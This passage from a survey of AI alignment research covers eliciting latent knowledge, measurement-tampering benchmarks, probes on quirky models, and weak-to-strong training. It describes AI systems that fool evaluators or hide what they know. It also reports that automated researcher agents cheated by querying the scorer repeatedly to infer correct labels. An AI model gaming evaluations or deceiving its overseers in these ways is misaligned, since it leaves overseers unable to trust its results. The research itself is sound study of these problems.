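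To describe the two possible outcomes, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The honest reporter finds the diamond's position in the predictor's net and translates it into one of the person's categories. The evaluation simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. A real network would be messier, but a method that fails in this simple case cannot be relied on in general.

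The research then proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where the method would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would keep working no matter how capable models became, so any coherent case, however unlikely, defeats a proposal. A defeated proposal could still work on many real models.

### Labels from someone who knows more

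One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Because the operator chose the actions, they can label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied this observer would give the wrong answer and score lower than an honest reporter.

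Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulator's answers would match the operator's on every example that the honest reporter gets right. The simulator would fail only when the vault's AI used an attack that no person could understand, perhaps one that corrupts the computer's memory through an unfamiliar property of transistors.

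AI assistants could help the operator learn more science, which would extend the labels to harder cases. The breaker replies that gradient descent may learn some things with less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. So with a similar amount of computation, the predictor could still contain facts that the best-informed operator lacks. The breaker's bad reporter now simulates that operator.

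### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If no set of labels separates the two reporters, developers can try to favour one of them by its internal structure. They would train the reporter to minimise

$$\text{loss on the labels}+\lambda\times\text{penalty},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The honest reporter and the simulator have the same loss, so whichever has the lower penalty wins.

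Training could penalise the reporter for complexity. A simulator needs a description of a person's whole picture of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while an honest reporter needs only a translation of the relevant concepts. Developers could shorten that translation further by training a separate reporter for each kind of question.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator stays the same length, because its length depends on the person it simulates, but the translation may have to grow. If the predictor describes the world in terms of fundamental fields, the translation may have to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects to determine how many people are in a room. If, for illustration, the simulator takes up 100 megabytes, a penalty on length favours a 10-megabyte translation but favours the simulator once the translation exceeds 100 megabytes.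 Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic, but they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to decipher.

Penalising computation time seems more promising. A simulator has to reason through a person's picture of the world even for a simple question, while an honest reporter can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This saving could grow as the predictor gets larger. But consulting a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables might take a lot of computation, and simulation might take little if the training questions need only easy reasoning. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because both reporters might fail to answer them, as they could if theq​uestion required decrypting a message. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever choice of questions might still give the honest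 reporter a lasting advantage, but they did not settle this.

A related approach penalises reporters that wait for late stages of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that needs it is suspect. The counterexample is a very competent robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever and only later decides whether to take it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe will therefore answer "safe" sooner than an honest one.

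Christiano and colleagues also considered checking answers for consistency across many scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating the viewer. To pass this check, it would have to take a huge number of other scenes into account before answering each question, and answering honestly might then take less computation.

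But consistency alone can't establish truth, since more than one story may be consistent. A bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass every check a person can apply. If how hard this is depends only on the person's picture of the world, then with a large enough predictor it again becomes easier than translating what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think there may be a consistency check that strongly favours honesty.

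### Which reporter is simpler

These counterexamples show that the simulator could be the simpler reporter, but not that it usually is. The honest reporter might be simpler because the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. The simulator might be simpler because it stops getting more complex once the predictor is much more sophisticated than the person.

Large language models complicate both arguments. Pre-training on human writing rewards a model for predicting what people would say, so the model already contains much of what a simulator needs. For the same reason, it probably represents many human concepts, which should shorten the translation. Since neither reporter has to be learned from scratch, the relevant comparison is how much training must add to produce each one.

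An honest reporter's advantage in simplicity also depends on the question. To answer "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", it needs only the right fact. But "What happened in the vault last night?" has thousands of honest answers, and to choose a useful one, it needs some idea of what the evaluator wants to know. That removes part of its advantage, though it still has fewer answers to consider than a reporter that may say anything the evaluator would accept.

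Developers can also reduce the advantage that label errors give the simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. They also note that a training method that could learn the honest reporter from 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. In their report, Christiano estimates perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

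### When the model's concepts do not match ours

A translation depends on matching the model's concepts with the person's. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when two ontologies divide the world differently. Such a mismatch can be serious under a proposal called imitative generalisation, in which developers would search for the change to people's picture of the world that lets them make the best predictions. People would then adopt that change and label the hard cases themselves. But the picture that gives the best predictions might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond or a robber. People would then predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

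A model might represent the world at a lower level than people do, using atoms instead of objects. It might also work at a higher level, forecasting events from sociological principles without reference to what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches between the model's concepts and people's that fit neither description. They were unsure whether the mismatch problem accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

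The original question can still have a correct answer in an unfamiliar ontology. Suppose a model represents a chair as a pattern in constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether it is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. The correct answer is yes, because something in the fields explains why the chair looks the same, and that is what people mean by "the same chair". If somebody had secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, it would look the same for a different reason, and the correct answer would be no. The translation therefore has to preserve the reason the chair looks the same, as well as its appearance.

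This becomes harder when the human concept is mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that represents viruses answering questions from people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the model should say that miasma was present, since the word refers to whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. In many cases between these two, it is unclear whether the people's concept applies.

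### Tampered measurements in miniature

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault scenario into experiments in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example in their four datasets has a text, several measurements of an outcome, and a hidden label for whether the outcome occurred. In a trusted set of easy examples, the measurements are always right. In an untrusted set, some examples are "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur.

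The vault dataset consists of short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond object in it, and lines of code by a "protector" and a "robber" then alter the list. Three measurements test for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness satisfies the hardness measurement, and altered functions falsify the other two. Each of the dataset's eight versions has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

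| Dataset | Hidden outcome | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, name | 25,000 per version |
| Stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | 3,825 |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten text | 5,313 |
| Code | A function is correct | Results of its test cases | 113,560 |

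Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of fake positives without using any hidden labels from the untrusted set. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. As an upper bound, they used the score of a model trained on the hidden labels.

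Some detectors used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). One probe learnt to recognise examples whose measurements disagree, because disagreement often means that tampering has partly failed. It beat the simple baselines on the vault, stories and text datasets but fell well short of the ceiling on stories and text. On the vault data, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper describes the gap to the ceiling as small in one place and large in another. On code, the most realistic task, no method gained much. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model predicting both the test results and the truth poorly.

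The result on the stories was more worrying. Probes trained on the trusted examples, which were easy and correctly labelled, scored significantly below 0.5 on the harder examples, which means they tended to rank fakes above real successes.

### Wrong answers with the right answer inside

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made models that give wrong answers in one context only. They trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of yes/no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when a question contained the name "Alice" and a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects 55. In questions about capitals, he thinks a region's most populous city is its capital.

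The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions to predict the correct answer. On those questions the model's output always matches the truth, so a probe could learn to predict either one, just as a reporter could learn to be honest or to be a simulator. They then applied the probes to Bob's questions, where the truth and the model's output differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

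The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. A stricter test trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score used here runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of true from false. A probe that had learnt Bob's answers scored 0.53, one that had learnt the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, and the best transferred probe reached 0.79. That is about 75% of the gap:

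$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.75.$$

Results varied widely around the average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment but 40% on science questions. Recovery also depended on details of the set-up. For one model, varying the wording of the questions cut average recovery across all probing methods from 63% to 41%, although the best method lost only four percentage points.

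A detector can also be useful without supplying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the model's normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged large departures from it. Their best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

These results are good evidence that a network can carry a usable signal of the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. But the researchers had trained every model on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made the signal easier to find. Bob's mistakes also follow crude rules that are nothing like a careful evaluator's beliefs. The experiments tested whether probes could separate the truth from the model's output, but not from what a well-informed person would believe, which is the distinction that matters for an evaluation simulator.

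### Honesty training and activation reading since 2025

Later work studies models that withhold information rather than models that make mistakes. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. The researchers recovered it both with black-box methods and with methods that read the model's internals. Two of the internal methods were the logit lens, which converts activity partway through the network into the words the model would be most likely to output at that point, and the sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They already knew the word, so they could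 check whether a method had found it.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Researchers have also developed more flexible methods, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which an outside decoder has to interpret. But it faces the same difficulty as the reporter in the vault. Its trainers can reward correct disclosures only where they already know what there is to disclose, and in those cases a persona that says what they expect to hear would do equally well.

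Another approach is to change the model's idea of its evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong. In deployment, the developers would then ask for answers fit for an ideal evaluator. If the model has learnt how answers should improve as oversight improves, it might extend the pattern beyond any evaluator it has met. Simulating the evaluator would then help the developers, because an ideal evaluator would accept only the truth. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so the model could also extend the pattern to an evaluator who is more thorough but still shares human blind spots.

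Honesty training has a firmer basis where the right answer is known. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) trains models to solve logical problems and to abstain when a problem has no answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning can collapse on this task, because a model whose attempts all fail gets no signal about what would succeed. The paper's method, Anchor, adds a correct solution to the model's attempts so that at least one always earns a reward. It consistently beat the alternatives on two datasets. A program can establish which of these problems are unanswerable, and whether the models would also abstain appropriately on questions without such a check is a separate question of generalisation.

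### Questions with no fact to report

All these methods assume that the model contains an answer, but some questions may not have one. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what Alice will say. As she pauses before speaking, she may have only several half-formed inclinations, and "what she is thinking" may be too simple a description to hold at that level of detail. If so, the model contains no answer to the question of what she is thinking, and better probes would not help.

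AI systems themselves may lack beliefs that people can interpret, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge. A language model that mentions bad luck in one context and superstition in another may have learnt only how different texts continue, without holding a settled view. The quirky models are evidence against this claim in general, since the signal for the right answer persisted when the output was wrong, but they don't show that a model has such a signal for every question people can ask.

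Christiano and colleagues respond by restricting the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. They ask for honesty only when a question has a clear meaning and one answer is unambiguously worse than another. They also look for evidence that the fact matters to the model's own task. In the vault example, some feature of the predictor's computation should track the diamond, and this tracking should help explain why its predictions succeed. If an AI assembled a strawberry from atoms, they would not require the reporter to say whether it was "really" a strawberry, but they would count it as a clear failure if the reporter claimed that it had grown on an ordinary plant.

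Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and people who remain safe can work out the harder questions later. But narrow answers miss some dangers. A very capable AI might choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer might never notice anything that looked like manipulation, and a narrow reporter would not have to mention the advertisement's effect. They hope to handle such cases by comparing how the viewer's values would have developed after many other advertisements, most of which would not have led to paperclips.

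The sceptical reply is stronger against broader uses of capable models, such as judging whether a research programme is promising. A model can honestly report its predictions about particular experiments, but if the judgement depends on how much weight a person gives each result, there may be no further fact for the model to report.

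## How far training on easy or weakly labelled cases carries

When developers cannot label the questions they care about, they can train a model on something else and hope that the training carries over. Researchers have tried three approaches. In easy-to-hard training, developers use correct labels for easier questions. In weak-to-strong training, they use labels for the hard questions from an evaluator that is weaker than the model and sometimes wrong. In unsupervised elicitation, they use no labels and look for a set of answers that is coherent according to the model. All three assume that pre-training has given the model most of the knowledge it needs, so further training only has to get the model to use it.

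### Easy questions as training data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested easy-to-hard training on school science questions, high-school and college science questions, general-knowledge trivia and mathematical word problems. They sorted the questions into easy and hard in seven ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. They then compared a model's accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no training. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

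$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions has then recovered 80% of the gap between no training and training on hard questions.

For Llama-2-70b, an open language model, the real figure was between 70% and 100% on the human measures of difficulty. The model often needed only eight or ten worked examples in its prompt to reach it. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, since ten school questions are too few to teach college physics. They also tested whether the examples merely showed the model what format to answer in. Trivial questions in the right format gave different results from real ones, so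 format alone did not explain the effect.

A high percentage here means that easy labels work nearly as well as hard ones, but the model can still be unreliable. In the invented example, it gets 42% of the hard questions wrong.

Easy labels can even be the better choice. When hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave better results on the college science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since even people who have or are studying for doctorates can be wrong 40% of the time on some specialised physics problems.

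The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on US eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Model size made little difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that some test questions were in the pre-training data, in which case part of the apparent generalisation would be memorisation.

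Developers also want abilities other than answering factual questions to carry over. They often train a reward model, which scores another model's answers in place of a human judge, and they need it to score answers for the right quality. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer et al., 2023) tested reward models in many kinds of new situation and found that they did not by default learn to judge whether an answer followed the instruction. They tended to favour answers that resembled internet text.

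### Labels from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves by putting a small language model in the place of the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy. This is the weak performance.
2. Let the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model (the "student") on those labels. The student's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
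3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the small supervisor model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap, and one that only matches the supervisor has recovered none of it.

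The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training computation as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely across the three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
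| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further pre-training on the text of the answers added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

The confidence term, an extra part of the loss, strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. For smaller students, adding it gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and no method helped in every setting. The weakest results were on preference prediction, which is important because developers use it to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

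A student model can do better than the labels it learns from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. On this account, each model is right on some cases that the other gets wrong, so the teacher's labels can correct some of the student's errors while the student keeps some of the answers that only it had right.

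Burns and colleagues also found evidence of this in the students' activations. A simple probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original large model, and 78% of the time after that model had learnt from the weak labels. A model fully trained on correct labels was right 82% of the time. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct distinction easier to read from the model's activations, though the researchers still needed correct labels to train the probe.

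### Why students do not copy every mistake

These results are compatible with Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, under which a robustly capable model trained to match its evaluator repeats any mistake it can learn to predict. The theorem's conditions did not hold, because the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had limited data and limited ability to predict the supervisor. With unlimited training data, Burns and colleagues expected students to copy the supervisor completely, giving a PGR of zero.

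The amount of training data affects whether a student model learns its labeller's mistakes. If an engineer overlooks time-zone errors in 40 of 1,000 code snippets, a student trained on 50 of those snippets will see about two of the mistakes. It may treat them as noise and keep judging time zones by what it learnt in pre-training. A student trained on all 1,000 snippets has enough examples to learn to overlook time-zone errors too, and doing so lowers its training loss.

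Burns and colleagues saw signs that students were learning their supervisors' errors. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find that point only by checking against correct labels.

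Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but this doesn't establish that the danger of copying errors shrinks as models improve. A larger model is not necessarily better at predicting a small model's mistakes, because it wasn't specifically trained to do so in pre-training. Human mistakes may be much easier for future models to predict, since these models learn from human writing. Burns and colleagues accept that their set-up may therefore make weak-to-strong training look better than it would with human supervisors.

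The confidence term avoids the theorem in another way, by changing training so that the student no longer gets the best score simply by agreeing with the evaluator. But the term rewards confident predictions whether or not they are true. It helps when the student's most confident predictions answer the right question, and could do harm when they answer a different one. This problem is more serious for methods that have no labels to correct them.

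### Finding answers without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced in 2022, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation for each ending, so that a probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

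$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

However, 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". It also does not distinguish truth from any other property that reverses between the two versions. If every question mentions a professor's opinion, "the professor agrees with this answer" may satisfy the formula just as well.

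Internal coherence maximisation, which Wen and others introduced in 2025, searches for a whole set of labels at once. It starts with provisional labels, then changes them to increase

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{the other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to label $y_i$ for statement $x_i$ after reading the other labelled statements, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts relative to the contradictions. The labels should therefore be predictable from one another and avoid contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. For small training sets, models trained on the resulting labels matched models trained on correct ones. But properties other than truth can also give coherent labels. If the statements are about politics, labels that separate left-wing claims from right-wing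 ones may also be easy to predict from one another.

### Conditions under which the methods fail

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test data make easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation look more reliable than they are. In those data, truth is often the most prominent distinction, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages.

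They compared prompting a language model directly with training a probe on its activations. One prompting method, bootstrapped few-shot, repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. In earlier work, its labels were about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximisation, and it used much less compute. The probing methods included contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

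Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment on unanswerable questions used the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and the one on computer commands used both. In the table, guessing again gives a ranking score of 0.5.

| Challenge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent features other than truth | A professor in the prompt endorses one of two solutions to a maths problem, at random | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy |
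| | One solution has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| | One solution is in a different tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| | Judge whether political statements are factually correct | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning more than fact |
| | Judge whether online comments are sexually explicit | All except bootstrapped few-shot followed toxicity about as much or more |
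| Imbalanced training sets | Train only on correct maths solutions | Contrast-consistent search and PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data |
| | Train only on incorrect maths solutions | The same two methods did as well or better |
| | Find malicious commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | No method exceeded 0.75, except the easy-to-hard probe at 0.87 on the 70B model |
| Impossible tasks | Judge maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Some ranked the maths at over 0.8, but all were too confident about the opinions |

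The clearest failure was on the political statements. Every method mostly labelled them correctly when the prompt was about political leaning, but nearly every method still labelled them by political leaning when the prompt was about factual correctness. A developer without correct labels would have received coherent answers in both cases, and might not have noticed that the second set was about political leaning rather than correctness.

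How well a method detects malicious commands can depend on the model it is used with. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with balanced data. The probe does not train on the commands, so an unusual mix of safe and malicious ones cannot affect it. Another, weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a detector could in principle get some of its score by recognising that model's commands.

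For the impossible tasks, Canavan and colleagues wanted extreme scores for the maths solutions, which are right or wrong, and middling scores for political opinions. They measured this with the share of the combined variance that comes from the maths scores:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

$G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu$ for their averages. If both sets of scores have the same average and spread, the result is 50%. If the averages match but the political scores have a quarter of the variance, the result is 80%. Every method without access to correct labels came out below 60%. Contrast-consistent search failed by separating the maths problems from the political opinions instead of separating true from false. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture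 of questions is unrealistic and may have made that failure more likely.

They also tried two ways of combining methods. In the first, they trained a probe on both the contrast-consistent formula and the correctly labelled number comparisons, hoping the easy labels would rule out irrelevant distinctions. In the second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by how well they agreed with one another or how well they did on the easy questions. Some combinations resisted some distracting features, as the PCA ensembles did on the political statements, but none was reliable across the challenges.

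These experiments did not test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, so they do not show that those would fail too. But the confidence term relies on a similar idea to the unsupervised methods, so it is reasonable to suspect a similar weakness.

### Weak-to-strong training by automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods. The copies could run experiments and share findings. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The nine agents reached 97% within five days and cost about $18,000.

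One of their methods, which scored 93%, combines several of the approaches above. It uses contrast-consistent search to find a feature in the student's activations that may represent truth. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the feature's scale means "true", because the contrast-consistent formula can't determine this. The student is trained mostly on examples where the feature and the weak labels agree, and is also adjusted to give confident answers that reverse when the two options swap places.

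The best method also worked on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

Another leading method, which had scored 78% on the small models, corrects weak labels by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The model's preferences were too faint in the new data for the method to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of extracting the preferences would help, but they had not tested one.

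The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could change one answer, see whether the score rose, and work out the correct label. On coding problems, they ran the code to see if it worked, without using the supervisor or what the student knew. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. But even without cheating, repeated scoring reveals information about the correct labels, so the 97% partly measures how well the agents could fit a method to one dataset. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the method itself is good.

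Other work in 2026 has produced smaller improvements. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more weight to labels when the weak model is confident about them. This raised the students' average score from 55.8% to 56.6% on four kinds of question from online forums. Training on human labels gave 53.9%, though another model did the scoring.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that automated researchers also found ways to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour. On deception, their methods closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. The automated researchers' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic limits these results to problems that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that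 they may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

### Experiments with hidden labels

All these experiments are limited to hard questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to score the models. They kept those answers out of training, but the experiments still measure only how well training carries from one part of the labelled domain to another. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort would produce a reliable label.

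If people can answer a question, pre-training text probably contains similar questions with good answers, which makes the model's knowledge easier to draw out. Knowledge that no person has would have to come from somewhere else, and might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly tested this with an image model that had learnt from pictures without any labels. When trained on labels from AlexNet, a much older image classifier, the model did significantly better than AlexNet. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled answers in pre-training. But people can recognise what is in those pictures, so the experiment does not test whether superhuman knowledge can be drawn out in the same way.

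Researchers also use the hidden labels in less obvious ways. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and chose which layer of the network to read by how well contrast-consistent search did there. Developers working in an unlabelled domain would have to make these choices without labels, and could easily end up with a worse method than the published one.

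Hidden-label experiments are still useful, especially when a method fails. A method that labels statements by political leaning when it is meant to label them as true or false should not be trusted on questions nobody can check. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may not work in conditions that the experiment did not include. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. If the method did not work, people might not find out until it failed catastrophically.

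Developers could measure how performance changes as the gap between easy and hard questions widens, and extrapolate. The fall from 74% to 57% between eighth-grade and third-grade examples is a small instance of such a measurement. But school grades reflect what people find difficult, and there may be no equivalent scale for questions people can't answer.

### When the hard task is alignment research

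The limitation matters most if developers want to use AI systems to make later AI systems safe. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train automated researchers to do work that is hard to verify, such as planning research projects. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next generation is safe. They argue that even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the work, the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment.

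Some people hope that training models on a widening range of checkable tasks will make them good at research judgement too. Models already write well, even though good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues think this is little evidence that models will do well on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, because people can usually recognise good writing and reward it directly.

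Developers might instead train a model on a task they can check that closely resembles the one they care about. For instance, to get a model that can design experiments to reveal dishonesty, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks require understanding how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model can become good at predicting their results without learning how to design a better test. The developers would also struggle to notice this failure, because they cannot reliably judge the new experiments.

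Combining evidence is another task that is hard to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and so are the people who review them. The overall assessment could then be wrong even if the uncertainty stated in each paper was accurate.

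Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a mistaken conclusion, but in alignment the mistake may be discovered only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

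To trust a substitute task, developers would need either a theory that predicts how training on it generalises or a way to check performance on the real task. Scalable oversight, which splits a task into parts, might provide this check. But some parts may still be hard to judge, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing substitute tasks on research projects that people completed after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers would know the results but the model could not have memorised them. These projects would be much closer to real alignment research than school science questions are. However, the labels would still be hidden rather than missing, and the completed projects would favour problems that people had been able to solve.

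## How goals learnt in training carry over to new situations

The experiments on easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training mostly measured whether a model's answers were right. A system that acts can also show goal misgeneralisation, where it remains skilled in a new situation but uses that skill for something its developers never wanted. Researchers first produced this deliberately in simple video games, where they could move a single object and watch how a trained agent (here, a network that chooses actions) responded.

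### Coins, cheese and keys

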